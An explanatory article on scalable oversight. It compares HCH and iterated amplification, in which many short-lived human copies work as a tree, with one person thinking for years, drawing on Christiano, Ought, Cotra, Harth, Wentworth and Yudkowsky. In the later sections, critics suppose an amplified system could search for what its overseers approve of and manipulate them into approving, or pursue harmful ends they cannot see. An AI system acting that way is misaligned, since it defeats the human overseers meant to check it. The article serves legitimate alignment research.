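# Many long-running copies of a human versus short human answers as a basis for overseeing AI

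## The two kinds of human judgment being compared

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to keep human supervision reliable when the AI system is more capable than an unaided supervisor. Supervision usually relies on human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, compare them or write their own answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to fit. Each item typically takes a person minutes. Several plans for supervising stronger systems rely instead on what a person would conclude after thinking for years with the help of many copies of themselves. Researchers disagree about whether short human answers can substitute for this longer deliberation.

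Suppose an AI system has written a 5,000-line change to a bank's payment software, and somebody must decide whether it is safe to install. A rater with ten minutes would have to read more than eight lines a second to see all of it, so the rater will skim, look harder at a few passages and rely on the AI's own description. Now suppose the same person has ten years and a thousand copies, where a copy is a duplicate of the person's mind, or a model that answers as the person would. At 2,000 working hours a year each, the copies have about 120 million times the rater's working time. They can read every line many times, rebuild the program, attack it, and discover that two harmless-looking functions 3,000 lines apart do something strange in combination.

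The larger figure is close to one in Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to the work of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Zhu gives 1,000 competent people working together for 10 years as an example of a team that could make real headway on preventing nuclear war. Assembling such a team is slow and expensive, and Zhu hopes an AI assistant could deliver similar benefits sooner and for much less money.

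### Four quantities inside "more human thinking"

The ten-year group differs from the ten-minute rater in the time each person has, the number of copies, what the copies can tell one another, and what each of them remembers. Changing one of these does not necessarily change the others. For instance, the group's total of 20 million hours could also be divided among 120 million people who work for ten minutes each, but none of them would have time to read the code.

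Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed measuring AI systems against people using the first two quantities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A "t-AGI", in his terms, does better than the majority of human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat these experts at answering questions about a short passage, a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers or negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. A "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t, and Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

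"Work together" can mean many things in that definition. The pair (t,n) does not distinguish eight billion people who may each send one message from eight billion who share offices and archives, so how much the copies can communicate has to be specified separately. This can range from exchanging nothing, with a program counting their votes, to talking freely and keeping a common library. The low-bandwidth overseer is near the silent end of this range and sees only very small pieces of information at a time, which limits how far any input can manipulate them. The drawback, according to William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), is that somebody has to work out how to divide tasks into pieces that small before training can begin.

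Memory is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a person can answer quickly by drawing on earlier, slower work. A reader of Ngo's post had spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and had developed his own concepts for thinking about it. If someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the consequences, even though nobody had raised that question before. Ngo thought it unfair to test an AI on the very questions that one expert had been studying, and said the task should be the month of research itself. "One second of thought" therefore means little unless we also know what the person remembers from earlier work on the same problem. In a short query, as the term is used for human feedback, the person has minutes or hours and remembers no earlier questions.

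### Five arrangements

Many combinations of the four quantities are possible, but five are enough to describe the proposals and experiments in this field.

| Arrangement | Time per person | Copies | What copies can tell one another | What each remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short query | Minutes or hours | One | Nothing | Nothing from earlier questions |
| One long thinker | Months or years | One | Nothing | Everything learned along the way |
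| Many independent short answers | Minutes or hours | Many | Nothing; a program combines the answers | Nothing from earlier questions |
| Tree of short-lived copies | Minutes to a day | Many | A sub-question down, an answer up | Its own question and the answers it has received, until it replies |
| Organisation of long-lived copies | Months or years | Many | Anything, including shared records | Everything learned along the way |

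The non-profit Ought, which studied how to divide up intellectual work, described the short-lived arrangements in a common notation in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. H is a worker with 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to H. One short query is f(x, n) = H(x), which solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes.

Collecting separate answers helps when the raters' errors are independent. If 101 raters each have a 60 percent chance of judging the code change correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, but that falls to about 2 percent if each rater has a 40 percent chance. Voting is less useful among copies of a single person, since they will tend to miss the same flaw for the same reason.

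A tree lets the copies build on one another's work. The person at the top of the code review might ask one copy whether the change touches the login procedure, and another whether any payment can go through twice. Each copy can divide its question again. Ought also describes a relay, in which each worker receives the task and the previous worker's notes, improves the notes and hands them on. Three calls are written H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where the number is how many calls remain. A relay is a tree with a single branch. It can continue for years, but anything that nobody wrote down, or that the next worker could not read in 15 minutes, is lost. The long thinker doesn't lose information this way, and neither does the organisation, where each member also has colleagues who have been learning for just as long.

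### Why human feedback comes in short queries

Training a model on human judgments takes a great many of them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports experiments on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Ordinary supervised learning required tens of millions of correct answers, which a computer could supply for free. Christiano and his colleagues note that getting them from an outside expert would have been prohibitively expensive.

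The cost of human labels grows with the time spent on each one. A million labels at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work, which 1,000 raters could finish in a month. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the labels would cost $5 million. If each label instead took a working month, the total would be 83,000 years of work and $5 billion, and the same 1,000 raters would need 83 years.

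Time is a difficulty as well as money. A model changes while it trains, so the questions worth asking about it change too, and a verdict that takes a month applies to a model that training has since replaced. Judgments that wait for real-world results take even longer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of two designs for a public transit system, where evidence about which served the city better would arrive with a ten-year delay.

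A query also has to be long enough for the person to both read the material and think about it. Ten minutes is enough to compare two paragraphs but far too little for 5,000 lines of code. The usual length of a query is therefore a compromise between the budget and the time the material requires, although some researchers also value a short limit as a safety measure. Language models do train on the products of long thought, including papers and books that took years to write, but long thought about the particular output a developer needs to evaluate is scarce.

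### HCH and strong HCH

If only short queries are feasible, one response is to ask how much an unlimited supply of them could achieve. The standard idealisation comes from *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), in which Christiano imagined a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano offered the process as the best precise version he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

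Rafael Harth, in a comment on the post, pointed out that this describes a family of schemes with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each human has to think. Written out:

HCH(h, t) maps a question Q to the answer h gives after thinking for at most time t. While thinking, h may ask a machine any question Q′, and the machine immediately returns HCH(h, t)'s answer to Q′.

Harth (2020) explains in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* that time freezes for a person in the tree while the copies below work on a sub-question, so the answer seems to arrive immediately. Without the freeze, as Ought observes, the whole tree would have to finish within the time given to the person at the top, which would defeat the purpose of asking. Real workers can't be frozen, so an experimenter has two options. The experimenter can stop the clock while the worker waits, but the worker goes on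 thinking, so the limit t no longer holds. Or the experimenter can bring in a fresh worker each time an answer comes back, but then the first worker's thoughts are lost unless they are in the notes. Ought prefers the second option.

The definition is circular, and readers of the post asked where the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree is infinite and nobody in it works on the question. The recursion stops if Hugh answers what he can and divides the rest into smaller questions. Christiano agreed that if the recursion never stops, the definition does not pick out a single HCH, and some of the candidates that satisfy the definition may be bad. One commenter's example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. A tree full of that answer satisfies the definition. Ought's version avoids infinite trees with a budget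 of calls, and each worker decides how many of the remaining calls a sub-question may use.

Even a finite tree can be very large. One example from the same discussion has ten levels, and each person in it thinks for one day and asks ten questions of the level below. It contains 1.1 billion people and about 3 million years of thought. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He added that this was hard to know, that most people were less optimistic, and that his guess assumed one improvement, pointers. A pointer is a reference to a piece of data that a worker can pass along without opening it, so a person with 15 minutes can help sort a list of a million entries. The commenter who had asked about the tree was unconvinced, arguing that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. Both were guessing, and they disagreed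 about how much of a subject can pass between people who each have one day to learn it.

In HCH, a copy receives one question, gives one answer and is finished. Strong HCH loosens this restriction. As Ought describes it, the asker receives an answer along with a pointer to the copy who gave it, in the state of mind that copy had reached, and can send that copy follow-up messages. Because each state is stored separately, the asker can also return to an earlier one and take the conversation in another direction. In Zhu's description, the copies can also talk to each other directly and read from and write to a shared external memory. He calls the version without these channels weak HCH and warns that "HCH" alone causes confusion, because most people use it to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

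In the table of arrangements, weak HCH is the tree of short-lived copies with no size limit. Strong HCH lies somewhere between the tree and the organisation, depending on how much follow-up a copy may receive. If each message gives a copy another 15 minutes and the copy keeps its state, forty messages amount to ten hours of continuous thought by one person. Anyone who relies on strong HCH in an argument may therefore be reintroducing long thinking, and needs to state how much.

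### Amplification, distillation and two related designs

HCH is a definition, and nobody can build it, but amplification and distillation are a way to approximate it with one real person and a trainable model. Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting them consult copies of themselves or AI assistants. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the amplification operator Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Distillation trains a faster model to imitate the output of the slower, amplified system.

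Suppose that at the start of a round, M already answers simple questions about code roughly as H would, but in milliseconds. In the amplification step, H receives a harder question, whether a change to one payment function is safe. H divides it into simpler questions, such as whether the function rejects negative amounts and whether two requests can reach it at the same moment. M answers these, and H reads the answers and writes a verdict. In the distillation step, the developer collects many such questions with their verdicts and trains a new model, M′, to go straight from the question to the verdict. In the next round, H works with M′ and can assess the safety of a whole file.

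Christiano and colleagues built a version of this in which the model starts out answering at random. At first its sub-answers are useless, and it learns only what the human can answer unaided. Once it can answer simple questions, the human can combine its answers into slightly better ones, which the model then learns. The human contributes little because a second model learns to predict how the human divides questions and combines answers, and then produces most of the training data. On puzzles that took tens of millions of examples to learn directly, between 6,000 and 24,000 requests for a decomposition were enough. However, a hand-written program played the human throughout. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks, and they expect realistic tasks to need many more requests.

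If every imitation were perfect, each round of training would add one level to the tree that the model imitates. A tree with ten levels, in which each member asks ten questions, would then take about ten rounds, although it has more than a billion members. In general, distillation cannot be perfect. Harth notes that each new model has to reproduce almost instantly the answers of a system that thinks for much longer, which is possible only where a faster method exists. An HCH tree could play flawless chess by dividing up every possible continuation of the game, but no model trained this way could do the same. The trained model also need not divide a problem the way the human does. Christiano and colleagues count that as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

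Two other designs also try to extend what a limited human judge can evaluate. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants that people have already trained help them evaluate the next, more capable AI. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

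## The case that many short thinkers can match one long thinker

Paul Christiano's plans for amplification depend on the idea that very many short-lived copies could do the work of one long thinker. Ought worked out how such copies might cooperate, and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defended the idea in 2021. They reason that someone answering a hard question spends most of their time on the smaller questions it depends on. In one of Christiano's examples, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew's competence, which depends on the competence of each member. Someone who already had good answers to the smaller questions could answer the hard one quickly.

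### Considered judgment

Christiano made this precise in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier version of the idea behind HCH. A person spends a few days on a question Q, using any normal method, such as writing programs, running experiments or talking to a friend. The person can also put any other question Q′ to an oracle, which immediately returns the answer they would have given after spending the same few days on Q′ with the same oracle. The answer the person writes down at the end is their considered judgment about Q.

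J is a function that takes a question and returns an answer, and R[J] is the function we get by giving the person a few days with J to answer each question. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since the person can always ask J and copy its answer. J is the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that another few days of reflection with J's help would change none of its answers. Christiano notes that at least one such J exists if J can choose among answers at random. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a transformation must leave something unchanged. The theorem doesn't show whether these answers are good.

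Christiano expects good answers because a person with J has good strategies available, and chess is his clearest example. To find out whether White can win from a position, the person lists White's legal moves and asks J about the position after each one. If J is right about those positions, the person will be right about the original. The person can recognise checkmate without help, so correct answers at the end of the game lead to correct answers all the way back to the first move, provided drawn games are handled with some care.

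Messier questions need other strategies. To find the best design for something, the person can have J compare candidates two at a time, so the person only has to be able to judge which of two designs is better. The person can also ask J how to approach the question, what they have overlooked, or what might be wrong with their plan. Christiano thinks somebody using all of these strategies could do about as well as contemporary physics at working out which physical theory best explains our observations. He extrapolates this from the strategies and doesn't work through the steps.

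But Christiano also points out that a four-year-old with access to their own considered judgment would still play terrible chess and have nothing useful to say about political economy. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too. He suspects there is a threshold, which he calls universality, above which a person knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. He thinks an adult with a few days is probably above it. Human feedback comes from adults with minutes or hours, and the argument does not establish whether they are above the threshold.

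Even if everything works, the tree's only advantage over a long thinker is speed. A person with unlimited time and enough paper could play the part of every copy in turn, and so reach any answer the tree can. The difficulty is in showing that the tree can do as well as the person. A commenter on Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) was optimistic that a human thinking for a long time could exceed present human performance, but pointed out that amplification requires a stronger guarantee: that the same thing can happen within a particular structure.

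### What workers with 15 minutes can do together

Ought looked for structures that would work with a finite number of workers, each with 15 minutes. It wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of work would be enough. Its toy problem is 351 × 5019, which can stand in for a question too long for one worker.

A single worker has only 15 minutes. In a relay, where each worker passes notes to the next, a hundred workers have 25 hours in total, and a later worker can correct an earlier one or try a different approach. But the relay still works on only one thing at a time.

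Recursive sub-questions remove that restriction. The worker at the top asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, receives 1,505,700 and 255,969, and adds them to get 1,761,669. The two copies can work at the same time, and neither needs to know what the other is doing or what the result is for. Each can also split its question further. No worker has to hold the whole calculation in mind, but each question still has to be short enough to read.

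Pointers remove this limit too, because workers can pass on data that they have not read. To summarise a book of any length, a worker reads the first few sentences, gives a copy a pointer to the rest to summarise, and combines that summary with the opening sentences.

With pointers, either a chain or a tree can run any computation. This is easiest to see with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape.

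To carry out one step, a worker receives the current state and a pointer to the current cell, opens the cell, looks up the rule, writes the new symbol and hands the new state and position to a copy. Ought suggests storing the tape as a list in which each cell has pointers to its neighbors, so that the next worker can move either way without seeing the rest of the tape. Christiano's oracle can do the same for any computation that fits in a gigabyte of memory, because the person advances the computation by one step and asks for the result of the remaining steps.

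This way of computing is very slow: at 15 minutes a step, a billion steps would take about 28,500 years. More importantly, the construction makes no use of the workers' judgment, since they only follow a table of rules. It does show that a 15-minute limit puts no computation permanently out of reach. If human thinking is a kind of computation, then some program reproduces the long thinker's thoughts, and short-lived workers could run it. But somebody would need that program first, and anyone who had it could run it on a computer instead. Amplification depends on the workers finding a good way to divide the problem themselves.

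Alex Zhu, in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, gives an optimistic account of how many short thinkers would match one long thinker. One copy makes some progress on a question and shares it with another copy, who makes a little more, and so on for as long as the question requires. If such a chain can stand in for one long thinker, then a tree of many chains can stand in for a team, then for a corporation, and eventually for the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States. The later steps are fairly easy to accept once we grant the first, so the argument depends mainly on whether a copy can pass on its partial progress without losing what made it useful.

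Zhu thinks many tasks are easier to divide than they appear. For example, he divides progress on a difficult mathematics problem, which looks like a single act of insight, into thinking of possible approaches and then trying each one. To think of approaches, separate copies can each take one feature of the problem and ask whether they have solved anything similar.

Mistakes are another difficulty, since a bad decision by the person at the top makes the final answer wrong even if everyone else does well. Ought proposes keeping each worker's page open after it produces an answer, so that later workers can improve it and the changes can spread to other pages. It also proposes letting workers call up a record of the whole tree and ask copies to look for faults that nobody could see from one page. Ought recognised a circularity in this, because workers who each see a small part would have to reason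 about an enormous computation, which they may be unable to do until they have solved the problem of thinking together.

### Cotra's house and the 2021 exchange

Cotra's main example came from an argument about contracts. In 2021 she proposed that researchers practise oversight on models that might already outperform some people at a task such as giving health advice. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, compared this to a business owner getting a contract from a lawyer. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but knows no law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth thought people had struggled with this kind of problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

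Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested letting the owner study the relevant law for a year. He said this is too expensive in ordinary life, but that one hope behind amplification is to do something similar with AI. Wentworth objected that amplification adds people and does not give any one person more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely, and said the hope was that a team of perhaps 2^100 copies of the owner could draft the contract as well as an owner who was already an expert. Wentworth replied that he saw no reason to expect HCH to give the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time, and asked where the idea came from.

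Cotra answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety, walkability and price. She could examine them all herself if she had enough time. If she had many clones instead, she could send a different one to check each feature of each neighbourhood, have others form an overall view of each neighbourhood, and run a knockout tournament to find the best.

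Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 24 features to check. That makes 6,000 neighbourhoods and 144,000 checks. At 15 minutes per check, one person would need 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work, before starting to compare anything. If every stage takes a copy 15 minutes, the army's schedule looks like this:

| Stage | Tasks | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Check one feature of one neighbourhood | 144,000 | 15 minutes |
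| Combine 24 reports into one summary | 6,000 | 30 minutes |
| Compare summaries in pairs, over 13 rounds | 5,999 | 3 hours 45 minutes |

The tournament takes 13 rounds because each round halves the number of neighbourhoods, and 12 rounds would be enough for only 4,096. The copies work about 39,000 hours in total, slightly more than the single person's 36,000 hours of checks, but they finish in 3.75 hours. That is the schedule's serial time, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The schedule's parallel width, the number of copies that work at once, reaches 144,000. Doubling the number of neighbourhoods would double the width but add only 15 minutes to the serial time.

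The tournament can tolerate some mistakes if several copies judge each comparison. If each comparison picks the better neighbourhood 95 percent of the time, the best one has only about a 51 percent chance of winning 13 in a row. Giving each comparison to three copies and taking the majority raises this to 91 percent if their errors are independent, though copies of one person may make the same mistakes. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* calls this general approach reliability amplification, and Christiano considers it an important part of the plan.

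House-hunting suits the copies well because Cotra can list the features before anyone starts. A long thinker might notice in the fortieth neighbourhood that aircraft noise matters a lot, and go back to the first 39. The copies could deal with this too, because whoever noticed the noise would report it, and the person at the top would add a feature and run the process again. Even a hundred such changes of mind would take 375 hours, which is less than ten weeks of work. The method works badly only if there are very many changes of mind, or if one person has to see many neighbourhoods themselves to notice that something matters.

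Wentworth replied that the example simply assumes that problems factor, meaning that they divide into parts people can solve separately. Cotra accepted this but narrowed the assumption. Oversight only requires dividing the question of how good the AI's proposed action is into manageable parts. This may be easier than dividing up every question a long thinker could answer, although some proposed actions will be hard to judge for the same reason they were hard to think of.

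Raemon, another commenter, had understood that the hope was for a big chain of short thinkers to divide up their goals well enough to be comparable to one human thinking for a long time, and that Ought existed to test this. Christiano said that this was what he had in mind, but that nobody knew whether all would go well. He also thought it unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and regarded HCH as one way of making the phrase precise.

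Adam Shimi, a researcher who had written about HCH, traced the comparison to Christiano's early posts. He thought the post defining HCH definitely claims that it captures a person's judgment after long thought, but he left open whether the claim is true. Shah said that he had probably picked up the idea from long comment threads, and that it did not need to be literally true. The safety argument needs only a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert, and he saw the comparison with a long thinker mostly as an "intuition pump" for why that might be possible. Wentworth found this version more sensible, and Shah agreed with him that HCH is not structurally equivalent to one person thinking for a long time.

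After this exchange, the defenders' claim was therefore weaker than Zhu's, which begins with a tree that can emulate one long thinker. Their claim is also easier to test, because experimenters can compare a team of non-experts with an expert on a particular task, but can't compare the team with a person who has thought for 10,000 years.

### From no calculus to general relativity

In Cotra's example, every copy already understands what it has to check. Christiano's guess about general relativity is more ambitious, because the people in that ten-level tree start without the concepts they need. Each person has one day and can ask ten questions, except those at the bottom level, who have nobody to ask. They make up nine-tenths of the tree's 1.1 billion people, and each must answer using only what they can work out alone in a day.

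How long such a tree takes depends on how people ask their questions. If everyone asks all ten at once, the longest chain has one person at each level and takes about ten days. If everyone waits for each answer before deciding what to ask next, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes the full 3 million years. Learning physics from scratch would involve a lot of waiting, since it is hard to know what to ask about curved space before understanding rates of change. In HCH, time is frozen for people while they wait, but real workers would have to wait the full time. Complexity theory has results on which computations extra workers can speed up.

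The commenter who doubted that anyone could become fluent in calculus in a day also asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. The discussion under the post contains no answer. Christiano had raised much the same difficulty in *Capability amplification*. He imagined asking people who have never encountered calculus, and who have one day each, to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nothing we could show such a person would make them understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who would still need to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard, and that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly did not address it.

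A person can apply a rule of calculus without being fluent in calculus. Someone can learn in a few minutes that the rate of change of xⁿ is n times xⁿ⁻¹, and use this correctly without knowing why it holds, while other copies check the proof. A large enough library of such rules might let people with one day each carry out long derivations. It is harder to see how they would invent the rules, or recognise which one the theory needs next, if none of them understands how the parts fit together.

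Zhu similarly asks how people who know no calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this is difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where knowledge would accumulate in the shared memory and each person would be a worker in a larger system, like an ant in a colony. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he admits that he is still somewhat confused about the details. He also switches from weak to strong HCH to answer the question, which is relevant to Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint, in a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that he sees no single concrete version of the scheme that works.

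Zhu also argues that a person of above-average ability who knows only arithmetic could, given enough time, prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. He thinks this seems absurd because we have poor intuitions about very long periods. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time needed by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120, three drops lower, would then need a million times as long, or 2 billion years.

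The calculation is correct, but every figure in it is a guess, and so is the assumption that a less able person makes the same progress more slowly and never gets permanently stuck. It also assumes one person who remembers everything. A tree in which each person has one day and asks ten questions would need 13 levels to contain 2 billion years of work, only three more than the general relativity tree. The dispute is about whether those years would be worth as much when divided into single days as when one person works through them continuously.

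### Long thinkers divide problems too

Rafael Harth compared the person at the top of an HCH tree, who has perhaps an hour, with a single person who thinks for a hundred years. He argued that the long thinker also divides problems, whereas sceptics tend to say that the tree must divide them while the long thinker can consider them whole.

Harth asked readers to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads and write down every thought that came up. Most people will produce something like 10 × 17 = 170, then 2 × 17 = 34, then 204. They divide the problem without being told to, because they cannot solve it in one step. Choosing a present for a friend is similar. Once the obvious ideas run out, we ask what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about recently. Harth thought it would be hard to find any example of extended thinking that did not produce sub-problems. His evidence is introspective and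 his examples are small, but if he is right, the mere fact that HCH divides its questions is no objection to it.

He then identified two disadvantages for the person with an hour. First, the long thinker can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, using each answer to ask a better question, while the person with an hour can do so only a few times. Second, copies can communicate only through text. If part of the tree works for 1,000 hours, the person who asked receives its written answer but none of the understanding behind it. Skills learned from seeing many examples are especially hard to pass on this way.

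Harth gave a simple model of the alternation. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding of the problem by a fixed proportion c, because people who understand more ask better questions. After n answers, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ⁿ. If the tree's answers are excellent and each adds 10 percent, a person with time for ten questions ends up with 2.6 times the understanding they started with. If the long thinker's own hurried answers each add a thousandth as much, or 0.01 percent, the long thinker catches up after about 9,500 questions and keeps going after the person in the tree has run out of time. The model depends heavily on exponential growth, which Harth supported with everyday examples but did not measure.

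The defenders have two replies. The first is that the person in the tree can ask which questions to ask, as Christiano encourages in his definition of considered judgment. Harth answered that finding the ideal questions is probably about as hard as solving the problem, since good questions usually come from earlier attempts. The second is that the person can write down their progress and pass the whole problem to a fresh copy, as in Ought's chain of notes. This removes the limit on how often the group alternates between asking and answering, but the result then depends on the notes. Each copy is asked for the best way to continue given all that the group has found so far, which the previous copy has to write down and the new one has to absorb. Relay experiments are meant to measure how much is lost in this handoff.

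Harth expected the losses to be serious. He concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent unless it could solve problems by trying every possibility, and he thought that strong HCH would help only a little. He also made a testable prediction, giving an 85 percent chance that Ought would fail to show a group solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if the group was structured like strong HCH, its members did not know the material, and each person had at most 30 minutes. Before working through the argument, he would have said 50 to 60 percent.

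## The case that some thinking cannot be divided into short pieces

Harth's doubts were about how much a group loses each time one person hands work to another, but two critics go further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that some inventions need more understanding than anyone can acquire in a day, and that if a tree of short-lived copies produced them anyway, the copies would not control the tree. John Wentworth argues that people are bad at dividing problems and that adding copies does not make them better at it.

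### An invention without a metaphor

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) gives Yudkowsky's answer to a challenge from Christiano to name a task that Christiano's kind of system could not manage. Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that each run for at most one day. The agent starts with only a knowledge of arithmetic but is smart enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks, without running an AGI's program by hand.

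Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how the slope of the error along each weight changes as any weight changes. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation uses this information to choose better adjustments without writing out the table. A short calculation gives the table's effect on any single direction of change, and a series of these calculations leads to a good adjustment.

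If g(w) is the list of slopes at weights w, H is the Hessian and v is a direction, the short calculation is:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)] / ε, for a very small number ε.

Someone who knows only algebra could do this subtraction and division if a colleague supplied the slopes, but Yudkowsky doubts that a group of such people would ever think of doing it. Acceleration, the rate at which speed changes, is a familiar metaphor for a single second derivative. He knows of no metaphor for Hessian-free optimisation that would let someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus use it in an engineering design. Even if a good metaphor existed, he thinks a person who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. He admitted that the method was already out of date, and chose it only because it is hard to explain in everyday terms.

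Christiano thought that, with moderate training, people could learn to break this kind of task into tiny pieces without having to act like parts of a machine. In 2018 he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. These would be partial, because the full tree of subtasks would be too large. Ordinary people would stand in for some parts of the tree and spell out the detailed reasoning for any part a sceptic challenged.

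Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano said he thought they had not. Researchers were then working on physics problems, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimisation. He was happy with the progress but said it was much slower than he had hoped, and he invited the reader to treat another slow year as further evidence.

### When nobody in the tree understands the result

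In Yudkowsky's challenge, either someone in the tree understands the whole invention or nobody does. If someone does, that person has learned calculus and a good deal about neural networks, which takes more than a day. If nobody does, the workers are carrying out a larger program whose purpose they can't see. This is always possible, because workers who can pass pointers can run any program, but Yudkowsky thinks it defeats the purpose of using people. He compares the workers to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

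Yudkowsky explains the danger with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined an English speaker who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole answers questions in Chinese, but the person inside understands none of them. Yudkowsky notes that this person could not use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, kind and honest workers could not stop a program from using Hessian-free optimisation for harmful ends if they understood neither the method nor the thoughts that involve it. Permission to break the rules would not help them, because they would not know when to do so.

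In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, while nobody has an overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps fair. Yudkowsky also worried that a large enough tree might end up searching for whatever its members approve of most. Something much smarter than the members could then learn to manipulate them into approving.

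Christiano agreed that a system made of well-meaning parts can still behave badly, but he argued that this happens because some process in the system optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. The workers would not need to understand the whole result, provided that each step in building the system was safe. Christiano accepted that the original problem would remain if the tree could make progress only by running a powerful search that nobody understands. He therefore thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by running experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

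One reader suggested that ordinary companies are a middle case. A company can do things that no employee fully understands, yet it rarely does anything wildly contrary to what its executives want, because they roughly understand the whole and rely on managers for the details. This weakens the dilemma, since rough understanding at the top may be enough to keep a system under control. But executives and the managers whose reports they read usually have years to build their understanding, while the person at the top of Christiano's tree has a day.

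Yudkowsky said that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos would partly remove the difficulty and "could do nice things", though it might still go wrong in other ways. As he understood Christiano's plan, it ruled out such a civilisation because nobody could collect enough month-long examples for training, and a realistic version would start with agents less capable than Christiano. He was not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

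Another argument by Yudkowsky, based on the game of Go, limits this concession. AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for amplification, improves by searching through possible moves and training a network to imitate the results. The rules of Go determine who won, so there is an outside check on whether it is improving. Yudkowsky imagined a different program that finds slightly better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training networks to imitate longer and longer runs would not take it past that point, and without an outside score nothing would reveal that it had stopped improving. A tree of copies has no outside score either, only its members' opinions. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short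 time.

### Ten minutes, a day or a week

Some people who share Yudkowsky's worry think the length of each worker's life matters a great deal. One commenter doubted that a tree could do a year of first-rate scientific work. Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists working one after another, for a week each, could not match one scientist working for a year. The commenter said they probably could, even though each scientist would have to learn what the others had found. But the commenter did not think that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, unless they acted as parts of a machine. Assuming a 40-hour week, the ten million would have about 40,000 times as many working hours in total.

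The commenter's reason was that newcomers need time to catch up. If it takes two days to absorb everything the group has found so far, a scientist with a five-day week has three days left for new work, and the group loses 40 percent of its time. Scientists with ten minutes each never finish catching up, however many of them there are. On this view, workers become less efficient as their time shrinks, and below a certain length of time they stop making progress that depends on what earlier workers understood.

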